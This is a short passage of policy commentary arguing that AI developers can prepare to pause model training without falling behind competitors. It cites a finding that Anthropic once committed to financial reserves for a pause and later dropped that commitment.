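Preparing for a pause is also compatible with the competition argument. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but later removed the promise. No other framework they examined contained such a promise. Apart from the cost of capital, a developer doesn't fall behind by holding enough cash to survive six months without a new model. That cash would also make it much easier for the developer to obey the laws that Amodei and Altman say they want.
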